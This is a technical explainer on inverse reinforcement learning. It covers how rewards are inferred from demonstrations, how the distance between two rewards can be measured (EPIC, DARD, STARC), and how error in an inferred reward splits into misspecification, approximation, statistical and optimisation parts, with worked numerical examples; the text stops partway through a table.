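# Statistical, optimisation, approximation and misspecification error in inferring rewards from behaviour

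## Inferring rewards from behaviour, and the classical split of learning error

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that use a record of an agent's behaviour to infer what it wants. The record consists of demonstrations, such as the routes that drivers took across a city, and the person or agent who produced them is called the demonstrator. The output is a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation so that an agent pursuing high reward would behave roughly as the demonstrator did. Engineers use these methods when nobody can write the objective down by hand. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe to be the largest published application, at Google Maps, where a team fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality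 of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

Suppose such a function turns out to be wrong, and cyclists keep getting directions over a hill they want to avoid. The team could collect more trips, fit a larger network in case the present one cannot express what cyclists care about, or let the fitting procedure run longer. It could also revise its model of how cyclists choose, since some of them may never have heard of the flat path by the river, in which case their not using it is no evidence that they dislike it. Each remedy addresses a different fault, and money spent on the wrong one is mostly wasted. For example, buying another hundred million trips from people who don't know about the river path would make the team's estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong.

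Learning theory has a standard way to account for statistical, optimisation and approximation error in ordinary prediction problems. Whether it also works for rewards depends on how people infer them.

### The decision problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a transition rule $P(s'\mid s,a)$ giving the probability of each next state, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For a driver, the state might be the junction she is at, the action the road she takes next, and the reward the negative of the minutes that road takes, less a further amount for any toll. The discount factor reduces the weight of future rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as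 an immediate one.

A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the discounted reward that an agent following it can expect to collect:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

The optimal value of a single action, $Q^*(s,a)$, is what the agent gets by taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards:

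$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and looks for a good policy. A planner is any procedure that computes the policy a given reward implies in a given environment. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from samples of a policy.

### Three models of the demonstrator

To infer a reward from behaviour, we must first assume a rule that turns a reward into a policy. This rule is called the behavioural model, and three such models are in common use.

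The oldest model assumes that the demonstrator is optimal and always takes the action with the highest $Q^*$. Ng and Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, looked for a reward under which the demonstrator's policy beats every alternative by a margin. But an optimal policy generally picks one action per state with certainty, while real records contain many cases of different actions in the same state. If a driver turns left at a junction on Monday and right on Tuesday, the model gives one of those turns a probability of zero.

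A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator prefers better actions but doesn't always take them:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\{\beta\,Q^*(s,a)\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{\beta\,Q^*(s,a')\}}.$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how reliable the demonstrator is. If she chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, she takes the better one 73 per cent of the time at $\beta=1$ and more than 99 per cent at $\beta=5$. Ramachandran and Amir built Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning on this rule in 2007. Rawat and Rust point out that this rule amounts to treating the randomness as error, because its values are calculated as if the demonstrator will act perfectly from the next step on, even though the rule implies that she won't.

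The soft-optimal policy, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced to the field in 2010 under the name maximum causal entropy, removes that inconsistency. Here the demonstrator maximises expected reward plus a bonus for randomness, where the measure of randomness is the entropy of her choice, $-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, works out the solution with the bonus at unit weight. The choice rule has the same exponential form, but the values inside it now take the later randomness into account:

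$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\{Q(s,a)-V(s)\},\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a),$$

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The difference from the Boltzmann rule can change predictions a great deal. Suppose a left turn at a junction leads to one road home, and a right turn leads to a second junction with ten roads home. All eleven routes give the same total reward, with no discounting. A Boltzmann-rational driver sees two equally good turns and goes left half the time. A soft-optimal driver with unit bonus goes left one time in eleven, or about 9 per cent of the time, because the right turn leaves her more routes to choose from.

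Economists derive the soft-optimal formula from different assumptions. In their dynamic discrete choice models, a person always takes the best option, but the analyst can't observe everything she cares about and treats the unobserved part as a random shock from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel. Kang proves that, with the scales matched, this model and the soft-optimal one imply the same distribution over states and actions. An analyst therefore couldn't determine from any amount of behavioural data in this setting whether a person's choices vary because she likes variety or because she has hidden reasons.

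### Fitting a reward

Given a behavioural model, the standard way to choose a reward is maximum likelihood. Write $r_\theta$ for a reward with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy that the behavioural model attaches to it. With $N$ demonstrations, the analyst looks for the $\theta$ that maximises

$$\hat{\ell}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(a_{it}\mid s_{it}),$$

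the average log-probability of the actions that the demonstrator actually took. The reward appears in this expression only by way of $\pi_\theta$. Bayesian methods use the same likelihood but combine it with a prior and return a distribution over rewards instead of a single best one.

In practice, the analyst fits $\theta$ iteratively. She starts from a guess, runs the planner to get $\pi_\theta$, and calculates or simulates how often an agent following $\pi_\theta$ would visit each state and take each action. She then compares those frequencies with the demonstrations and adjusts $\theta$ to narrow the gap. For a soft-optimal demonstrator and a reward that is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes, tolls and metres climbed, Rawat and Rust give the adjustment as the demonstrator's discounted feature totals minus the totals expected under $\pi_\theta$. If real drivers pay one toll per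 trip and the simulated ones pay three, the weight on tolls decreases. The analyst repeats these steps until the totals agree.

Each pass requires solving a whole planning problem, which takes most of the computation. The textbook method solves the soft-optimal equations by applying them repeatedly, and each sweep is only guaranteed to shrink the remaining error to $\gamma$ times its previous size. At $\gamma=0.99$, guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction takes about 460 sweeps for each candidate reward, and the loop tries many. On large problems, people solve the planning problem only approximately. Guided cost learning, a method for continuous control tasks such as those in robotics, runs just a few iterations of the planning step before each reward update.

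### The classical split

The classical split of error for ordinary prediction problems comes from supervised learning, where a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2018) describes the task of deciding whether a document discusses politics. Each example is a document $x$ with a label $y$, yes or no. A common approach records which words in a fixed vocabulary appear in the document (the vocabulary has 47,152 words in one standard collection of news stories), gives each word a weight, and answers yes if the weighted sum passes a threshold. A loss function measures how bad each wrong answer is. The expected risk $L(f)$ of a rule $f$ is its average loss over all the documents it might be given, and the empirical risk $L_n(f)$ is its average loss on the $n$ available examples.

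Four rules matter here. The best rule of any kind is $f^*$, and even it will get some ambiguous documents wrong. The best rule in the family $\mathcal{F}$ that the program can express, here all weighted word sums, is $f_{\mathcal{F}}$. The rule in the family that does best on the actual sample is $f_n$. And $\tilde f_n$ is the rule that the fitting procedure returns, which comes within some tolerance $\rho$ of the lowest empirical risk. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, write the excess risk of the returned rule as a sum:

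$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\tilde f_n)-L(f^*)\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_{\mathcal{F}})-L(f^*)\big]}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_n)-L(f_{\mathcal{F}})\big]}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[L(\tilde f_n)-L(f_n)\big]}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

The expectation is over the random draw of the examples. The equation holds because terms cancel, and it assumes only that the rules in it exist. In the politics case, approximation error arises because a weighted sum gives the word "party" the same weight in a story about an election and a story about a birthday. Estimation error arises because a few thousand documents will contain coincidences, such as a local mayor who shares his name with a footballer. Optimisation error arises because training stopped before the computer found the best weights for those documents.

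The first two terms are never negative, but the third can be, in which case it lowers the total error. This can happen because $f_n$ is best only on the sample, so a procedure that stops short of it may find a rule that does better on new documents. Bottou and colleagues note that practitioners often stop early for this reason.

They also pull against each other. A larger family lowers approximation error, but usually raises estimation error and takes longer to fit. More examples lower estimation error and again cost time, while a looser tolerance saves time and raises optimisation error. Bottou and Bousquet distinguish two regimes by which budget runs out first. When examples are scarce and computing is plentiful, the analyst can drive $\rho$ close to zero, and only the old trade-off between approximation and estimation is left. When time is the scarce thing, a sloppy fit to many examples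 can beat an exact fit to few. Their bound on the total, for a family with $d$ parameters, has the form

$$c\Big(\mathcal{E}_{\text{app}}+\Big(\tfrac{d}{n}\log\tfrac{n}{d}\Big)^{\alpha}+\rho\Big),\qquad \tfrac12\le\alpha\le1,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ depends on the loss and the data. There is little point in pushing $\rho$ far below the middle term. One consequence surprised people at the time. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after looking at a single random example, is a poor optimiser by the usual standards, yet it gave the best guarantee on new data for a given amount of computing. The comparison of algorithms assumes a fixed linear family and a convex loss, so it offers no direct promise about neural networks.

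The three-way split has since become standard. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Large-scale Machine Learning*, call it an "acknowledged error decomposition". It is natural to want the same decomposition for rewards, with trips in place of documents and a reward class in place of $\mathcal{F}$.

### Where the analogy breaks

The first of two obstacles is that demonstrations don't include the reward, whereas the data in supervised learning include the target. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) explains that learning is called "supervised" because the learner can check whether an answer is correct, at least on the training examples. An analyst who sets some labelled documents aside can estimate the risk of the returned rule directly, and in practice people rely on such tests more than on bounds. Demonstrations record only states, actions and next states,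 so the reward shows only in its effect on the actions. Held-out trips can test whether $\pi_\theta$ predicts turns, but even a perfect score doesn't identify the true reward, because many rewards explain the same policy equally well.

An analyst who only wanted to predict turns could use the classical split unchanged, with the state as the input, the action as the label, and minus the log-probability of the action as the loss. A wrong behavioural model would be one more restriction on which policies the program can express, and any harm it did to prediction would count as approximation error. The classical split fails when the analyst wants the reward itself, because a wrong behavioural model can distort the inferred reward without harming prediction.

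Inferring rewards also differs from the classical setting because the analyst must assume how reward relates to behaviour, and that assumption may be false. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf stress that the standard theory assumes nothing about the distribution that produces the examples, and the sample shows whatever relation holds between documents and labels. A sample of behaviour does not show the relation between behaviour and reward in the same way.

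Suppose the drivers at the junction with eleven roads home are soft-optimal and all eleven routes are worth the same. Ten drivers in eleven then turn right. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann-rational drivers with $\beta=1$ has to explain those ten-to-one odds by a difference in value, so she concludes that each right-hand route is worth $\log 10$, or about 2.3, more than the left-hand one. Her fitted policy still matches the drivers exactly at both junctions. A million more trips or a larger reward class would not change her estimate, and the fitting procedure has already converged. The classical split has no term for this kind of mistake, so an account of error in inferred rewards needs a fourth term.

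## How to measure the distance between an inferred reward and the true one

"Reward error" has no definite meaning until someone chooses how to measure it. The analyst at the junction with eleven roads home inferred that each of the ten right-hand routes was worth about 2.3 more than the left-hand one, when all eleven were worth the same. A navigation service that used her estimate would send everyone right, and no driver would be worse off. Now suppose the left-hand route is better by 1. Soft-optimal drivers still mostly turn right, because ten of the roads are that way, and the analyst infers that the right-hand routes are better by about 1.3. Her estimate is again off by about 2.3, but the service now sends every driver the worse way.

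Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the Euclidean distance between two rewards, the square root of the sum of their squared differences at every point, can be large when the rewards express the same preference and small when they express opposite ones. Suppose a reward $R$ gives −10 to a ten-minute route and −20 to a twenty-minute one. The reward $100R$ expresses the same preference, but its distance from $R$ is about 2,214. The rewards $R/1000$ and $-R/1000$ are only about 0.045 apart, although the first favours the quick route and the second favours the slow one.

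### Rewards that rank policies alike

A better distance would be zero whenever two rewards give every policy the same rank by $J(\pi)$, the discounted reward an agent can expect from following $\pi$ from the start. Three kinds of change to a reward preserve this ranking.

Positive scaling, as in $100R$, is the simplest. Potential shaping is less obvious. It attaches an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state, and changes the reward to

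$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Here the reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state $s'$. Suppose a cyclist is either in a valley or on a hilltop, and at each step she stays or moves. The discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. Her true reward is 1 for each step she stays in the valley and 0 otherwise. The table shows this reward and two shaped versions of it.

| Step | True reward | Shaped, Φ = 10 on the hilltop | Shaped, Φ = 10 in the valley |
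|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the valley | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Climb | 0 | 9 | −10 |
| Stay on the hilltop | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Descend | 0 | −10 | 9 |

Later rewards cancel the 9 she gets for climbing in the middle column, even though it makes her look as if she loves climbing. If she climbs and comes straight back, she gets 9 and then −10, which discounting reduces to −9, so the round trip nets zero, as it does under the true reward. The shaping terms cancel in the same way along any path, and over an endless trajectory they sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where she starts and not on what she does. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case in which every state has the same potential.

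The last change, redistribution over next states, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the action's average reward. If a traffic light is red half the time, a reward of −2 when the driver finds it green and −4 when she finds it red has the same average as a flat −3, so replacing one with the other doesn't change any policy's expected return. This equivalence depends on the transition probabilities. If the city retimes the light so that it is red nine times in ten, the first reward averages −3.8 and the second is still −3.

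In a finite environment where every state is reachable, two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*).

### What unlimited behaviour can identify

Suppose we have watched a soft-optimal demonstrator for so long that we know her policy exactly, and we also know the transition rule and the discount factor. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that could have produced the policy. Choose any number $v(s)$ for each state. With the entropy bonus at unit weight, exactly one reward then makes the policy soft-optimal and gives each state the value $v(s)$:

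$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ unknown numbers, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. This leaves $n$ numbers free. For the cyclist, the policy gives two equations for the four entries in her table. All three columns satisfy both equations, so the policy doesn't determine any single entry. The remaining freedom is potential shaping again, with $v$ in place of $-\Phi$.

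If the analyst knows the weight on the entropy bonus, this freedom does not include scale, because doubling the reward makes a soft-optimal demonstrator's choices less random. Skalse and Abate state that, when the parameters are known, only shaping and redistribution leave the soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational policies unchanged. If the analyst must also estimate the Boltzmann constant $\beta$, the scale cannot be recovered, because doubling the reward and halving $\beta$ gives the same policy.

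An optimal demonstrator reveals much less, because we see which action she takes but not how strongly she prefers it. Cao and colleagues observe that even a constant reward fits her behaviour, because it makes every action optimal.

One way to narrow the candidates to a single reward is to collect a different kind of evidence. Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two soft-optimal agents with the same reward, but different discount factors or transition rules, can determine that reward up to an added constant. The two settings must differ enough that the resulting linear equations have no other solution.

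The other way is to adopt a convention. Economists usually fix the reward of one action in each state at zero. Kang gives the proof, which goes back to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Call the fixed action $a_s$. Its reward is zero, so the soft-optimal equations reduce to

$$V(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_s)\,V(s')-\log\pi(a_s\mid s),$$

which contains only known quantities apart from $V$ and has one solution. The values then give the rest of the reward. In John Rust's study of bus maintenance the fixed action is replacing the engine. For the cyclist, setting "move" to zero in both states selects the first column of the table, and setting "stay" to zero selects the last. Another convention sets the average reward in each state to zero under some reference policy, after accounting for later rewards. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized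 Reinforcement Learning*, instead choose the compatible reward with the smallest mean square over the states and actions that the demonstrator visits.

Kang calls the fixed-action rule a normalisation because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. This is right for the environment in which the demonstrator acted, but it can fail in others if the analyst stores the reward as a function of state and action only. Suppose a landslide blocks the road down, so that an attempt to descend leaves the cyclist on the hilltop. With the first column as her reward, she is indifferent between trying and staying put. With the last column, she collects 9 for every failed attempt, although the 9 was only compensation for arriving in the valley, and a planner would have her try forever.

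### EPIC, DARD and STARC

Three published distances account for these equivalences in the same way. The analyst replaces each reward with a standard representative of its class (canonicalising), divides the representative by its size to remove scale, and measures the gap between the results. The distances are pseudometrics, meaning that they are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality but can be zero between two different functions.

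Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the oldest of the three, EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It uses a distribution over states and another over actions, both of the analyst's choosing. With $S$ and $S'$ drawn independently from the first and $A$ from the second, the canonical reward is

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

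The averages remove the potentials. Shaping lowers every reward for leaving the hilltop by $\Phi(\text{hilltop})$, which lowers their average by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels the change. A similar term cancels the potential of the state she enters, and the last term removes any constant. The analyst then computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This distance runs from 0 for perfect correlation to 1 for perfect anticorrelation.

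EPIC can be computed without knowing how the environment works. However, $S'$ can be any state, so the formula uses rewards for transitions that may be impossible. This is harmless when both rewards are explicit formulas, but it is a problem when a reward is learned. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No training data resemble that event, so a neural network's reward for it is arbitrary, and EPIC includes such rewards in its averages.

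Their own distance, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), keeps the correlation step but draws the next states in the canonical form from a model of the environment:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

Here $S'$ is a state the agent could reach from $s$, and $S''$ is one it could reach from $s'$. The last term still pairs an $S'$ with an $S''$ that may not follow from it, but the two are close together. DARD needs a transition model, which the analyst may have to learn. Like EPIC, it removes shaping and scale but not redistribution.

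STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that removes all three. One version starts from a reference policy $\pi$, such as choosing actions at random, and computes its value $V^\pi$ under the reward in question. The canonical reward is

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big].$$

This canonical form is the advantage of each action: how much better it is to take $a$ now and follow the reference policy afterwards than to follow the reference policy from the start. It averages to zero in each state under that policy. Because the formula averages over next states, it removes redistribution as well as shaping. Skalse and Abate use a different canonical form, the member of the class with the smallest Euclidean length. With either form, the analyst can divide each canonical reward by its length and take half the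 Euclidean distance between the results, which gives a number from 0 to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Computing the distance requires the transition rule, or at least the ability to sample from it.

For the cyclist and a random reference policy, all three columns of the table have the same canonical form: 0.725 for staying in the valley, −0.725 for climbing, −0.225 for staying on the hilltop and 0.225 for descending. If an analyst instead infers that she only dislikes climbing, with a reward of −1 for going up and zero otherwise, the canonical form is 0.275, −0.275, 0.225 and −0.225, in the same order. Its distance from the true reward is 0.47, which is large, because even a constant reward, which encodes no preferences, is 0.5 from every reward that does.

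### Regret, at home and elsewhere

Regret measures the harm directly, as the value lost under the true reward by following a policy that is optimal for the inferred reward instead of one that is optimal for the true reward. If the cyclist starts in the valley, she loses nothing from the analyst's mistake, because staying there is optimal under both rewards. If she starts on the hilltop, staying and descending are equally good under the inferred reward. If the planner breaks the tie by staying, she loses 9, which is all she could have gained.

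Gleave and colleagues give several reasons to use distances other than regret. Measuring regret requires training a policy on the inferred reward, which takes a lot of computation, and if the policy does badly it is hard to tell whether the reward or the training was at fault. Low regret also shows only that the reward works in the environment where it was tested. In their example, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C second and B last. An agent that can reach A goes there, so regret is zero. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome. A STARC distance computed with all three destinations available would already be above zero, because it depends on how the rewards rank every policy, not just the best one.

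A distance computed in advance is useful to the extent that it limits regret. For two rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret under $R_A$ of using an optimal policy for $R_B$ is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B),$$

where $K$ limits how much more often the two optimal policies make any given transition than the coverage distribution does. The bound holds even in environments that nobody has tested, provided the coverage is adequate. But with uniform coverage $K$ can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For 100 states, 4 actions and $\gamma=0.99$, the factor multiplying $\lVert R_A\rVert_2\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$ can reach 64 million. A bound that loose shows that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero and not much else.

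The result for STARC is stronger in one respect. Whenever an inferred reward $R_2$ ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

for a constant $U$ that doesn't depend on the rewards. The loss is now relative to the range of what policies can achieve, and the bound covers policies that are only partly optimised. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form: at a large distance, some pair of policies really does have large regret. EPIC has no such guarantee relative to the achievable range. Two rewards might assign the same enormous values to teleporting and opposite values to everything a robot can actually do. Their correlation would be nearly perfect, while their policy rankings would be reversed.

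The difference also appears in practice, though less dramatically. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance built the same way. In a continuous robot-arm task, they had to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimates were far too high. A reward and its shaped copy, whose true distance is zero, appeared to be about 0.9 apart on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart. The estimates still put the test rewards in the expected order, so on problems of that kind STARC is better for ranking candidates than for measuring the size of an error.

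If the inferred reward will be used in a new environment, EPIC has the advantage that it can be computed without knowing the new transition rule. A STARC distance of zero holds only for the transition rule used to compute it. The two traffic-light rewards are at distance zero while the light is red half the time, but may not be if the city changes its timing. Skalse and colleagues reply that one should use the transition rule of the new environment, which works if somebody knows it or can sample from it. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If the next state is random regardless of what the agent does, and the reward depends only on the state, then all policies do equally well and a mistake about the reward causes no regret.

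### Ambiguity is not a fifth error

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, but how ambiguous a record is depends on what we want to learn from it, so ambiguity is not simply another error alongside too little data and a wrong behavioural model. Suppose we know exactly the policy of a soft-optimal cyclist. As Skalse and Abate note, every reward that fits her behaviour ranks policies the same way in the valley and hilltop where we watched her. However long we watch, though, we cannot learn whether a climb has a reward of 0 or 9 for her. Whether we can predict what she would do after a landslide depends on what the landslide changes. If she were strictly optimal instead, even her ranking of policies would be ambiguous, because always going to A does not reveal which of B and C she prefers.

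It is also hard to say how large a fifth error, for ambiguity, would be. For the soft-optimal cyclist, the ambiguity is infinite under Euclidean distance, because potentials can be arbitrarily large, but zero under STARC. In either case, the learner has made no mistake and could not have found a better answer with the evidence it had. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) likewise treats ambiguity and a wrong behavioural model as separate problems.

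More demonstrations from one environment reduce statistical error, but they never resolve ambiguity about the reward. Demonstrations from a second environment can resolve it, though this may turn the ambiguity into statistical error. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations from two environments may be badly conditioned if the environments are too similar, so that small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

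The analyst therefore has to deal with ambiguity before she divides up the error. She can normalise, either by selecting one representative from each class or by using a distance that is zero within each class. Belomestny and colleagues select a representative. They define their least-squares reward as the target and prove bounds on the distance to it, but state that this doesn't remove the ambiguity. Alternatively, the analyst can keep the whole set of compatible rewards and report what they have in common. If she does neither, she will find errors where there are none. Suppose two fits to the same cyclist return the first and last columns of the table. Both fits are perfect, but they are 13.5 apart in Euclidean distance, and the analyst may well blame a small sample or a fitting procedure that stopped too early.

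## The four components defined

Once the analyst has chosen a convention for handling ambiguity, she can break down the difference between the demonstrator's true reward and the wrong one her program returned. She defines three intermediate rewards that she would have obtained without some of her difficulties. These form a chain between the true reward and the returned one, and the four gaps between neighbouring rewards are the components of error.

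The field has no standard version of the chain. The one below combines Skalse and Abate's account of a wrong behavioural model with Bottou and Bousquet's three-way sum, which was not about rewards. Others could reasonably combine them differently. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (2020) is a precedent for extending the classical sum in this way. It adds a "bandit error" to the usual approximation and estimation errors, for the information missing when learners see the outcomes only of actions that someone else chose. For example, a news site's log records whether readers clicked on the headline they saw, but not whether they would have clicked on another.

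### Five rewards and four gaps

Skalse and Abate describe misspecification using two rules. One turns the true reward $r^*$ into the policy the demonstrator follows, and the other is the behavioural model the analyst assumes. With unlimited data, the analyst learns the demonstrator's policy exactly and chooses a reward that yields that policy under the assumed rule. If the two rules differ, that reward may not be $r^*$.

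Their definition of robustness requires that some reward reproduce the demonstrator's policy exactly. People may also behave in ways that no reward explains under the assumed rule, so it is more general to ask for the closest fit. Write $\pi^E$ for the demonstrator's actual policy and $\pi_r$ for the policy that the assumed model attaches to a reward $r$. The expected prediction loss is

$$L(r)=-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^E}\big[\log \pi_r(a\mid s)\big],$$

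where the average runs over the states and actions that the demonstrator produces. The sample version, $L_N(r)$, averages over the $N$ demonstrations that the analyst has. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) uses the same pair of objectives, written as log-likelihoods to maximise and with a discount on later steps. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the class of rewards that the learner can represent, the intermediate rewards are

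$$r_m=\arg\min_{\text{all } r}L(r),\qquad r_{\mathcal R}=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}L(r),\qquad r_N=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}L_N(r).$$

Misspecification error is the gap between $r^*$ and $r_m$, the best-fitting reward under the assumed model. It would remain even with unlimited data, unlimited computing and no restriction on the reward. Approximation error is the gap between $r_m$ and $r_{\mathcal R}$, the best reward in the limited class the learner can represent. Statistical error is the gap between $r_{\mathcal R}$ and the sample optimum $r_N$, and it arises because the demonstrations are only a sample of the demonstrator's behaviour. The fitting procedure may not find $r_N$, and optimisation error is the gap between $r_N$ and the reward the procedure returns, $\tilde r_N$.

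These definitions assume that each minimum exists and is reached by only one reward. The conventions for ambiguity handle rewards that differ only by shaping, but a minimum can also fail to exist. If a soft-optimal model is fitted to someone who always takes the same action, every increase in that action's reward improves the fit, so no finite reward fits best. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes deterministic demonstrators for the related reason that randomness in a demonstrator's choices makes the reward identifiable.

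### The pseudo-true parameter

Statisticians studied this kind of best fit long before anyone worked on inverse reinforcement learning. Classical results about maximum likelihood assume that the analyst's family of models contains the truth. Peter Huber gave general conditions under which the estimate converges to a definite limit even when the model is wrong. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, built a unified theory on Huber's result and emphasised how to interpret the limit, which econometricians now call the pseudo-true parameter.

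The pseudo-true parameter brings the model as close as possible to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the real probability of what happened and the probability that the model gave it. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. *Model Selection* (2019), a chapter of econometrics notes, gives the short derivation. The divergence equals a constant minus the expected log-likelihood, and the constant depends only on the truth, so maximising one minimises the other. For a demonstrator's policy this becomes

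$$L(r)=H(\pi^E)+D(\pi^E\,\Vert\,\pi_r).$$

Here $H(\pi^E)$ is the loss of someone who knows the demonstrator's action probabilities exactly, and $D$ is the divergence averaged over the states the demonstrator visits.

White's family of models includes everything the analyst assumes, both the behavioural rule and the limits on the reward, so the pseudo-true parameter of the model she fits is $r_{\mathcal R}$. The best-fitting reward $r_m$ is the pseudo-true parameter of a larger model, with the same behavioural rule but any reward allowed. White's theory doesn't require separating $r_{\mathcal R}$ from $r_m$, but an analyst needs to separate them if she wants to know whether to enlarge her reward class or revise her account of the demonstrator.

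White also warned that the limit may not equal the quantity of interest. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) draws this distinction for soft-optimal models. If the behavioural model is wrong, the "model-implied reward" is still well defined, but it may differ from the "structural reward", which is what the agent really cares about.

### A choice between now and later

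Suppose a shop repeatedly offers a customer a choice between a small voucher today and a better one next month. The small voucher has a reward of 1, which the analyst knows. The better one has a reward of $x$, which she wants to infer, and its true value is 2. The customer halves the value of anything that comes a month late, so the better voucher is worth $0.5\times 2=1$ to her at the moment of choice. Her choices are noisy, and the log-odds that she picks "later" equal the difference in value:

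$$\log\frac{P(\text{later})}{P(\text{now})}=0.5x-1=0.$$

The customer therefore picks "later" half the time. The analyst has the right choice rule but the wrong delay factor. She assumes the customer multiplies delayed rewards by 0.9, so her model's log-odds are $0.9x-1$.

With unlimited data, the analyst sees a fifty-fifty split and solves $0.9x-1=0$, which gives $x=1.11$. The misspecification error is −0.89, because she mistakes impatience for a low valuation of the better voucher.

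Suppose her software stores rewards only in multiples of 0.5. The candidates on either side of 1.11 are 1.0, which predicts "later" 47.5 per cent of the time, and 1.5, which predicts it 58.7 per cent of the time. Since 1.0 comes closer to the real 50 per cent, it is the best reward in the class, and the approximation error is −0.11. The true reward, 2, is also a multiple of 0.5, but that doesn't remove the error, because the best-fitting reward under the wrong delay factor is 1.11.

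The analyst has only 100 choices, and in 60 of them the customer picked "later". An indifferent customer would pick "later" 60 or more times in about 3 per cent of such samples, so this one is unlikely but plausible. If the software allowed any value, the best fit to this sample would be 1.56. The best multiple of 0.5 is 1.5, so the statistical error is +0.5.

Finally, suppose the search for the best value starts at zero, moves up in steps of 0.5 and runs out of time after one step. It returns 0.5, so the optimisation error is −1.0.

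| Reward | x | Predicted share of "later" | Step in x | Loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, with the real delay factor | 2.00 | 50.0% | – | 0 |
| Best-fitting reward under the assumed model | 1.11 | 50.0% | −0.89 | 0 |
| Best reward in the class | 1.00 | 47.5% | −0.11 | 0.0012 |
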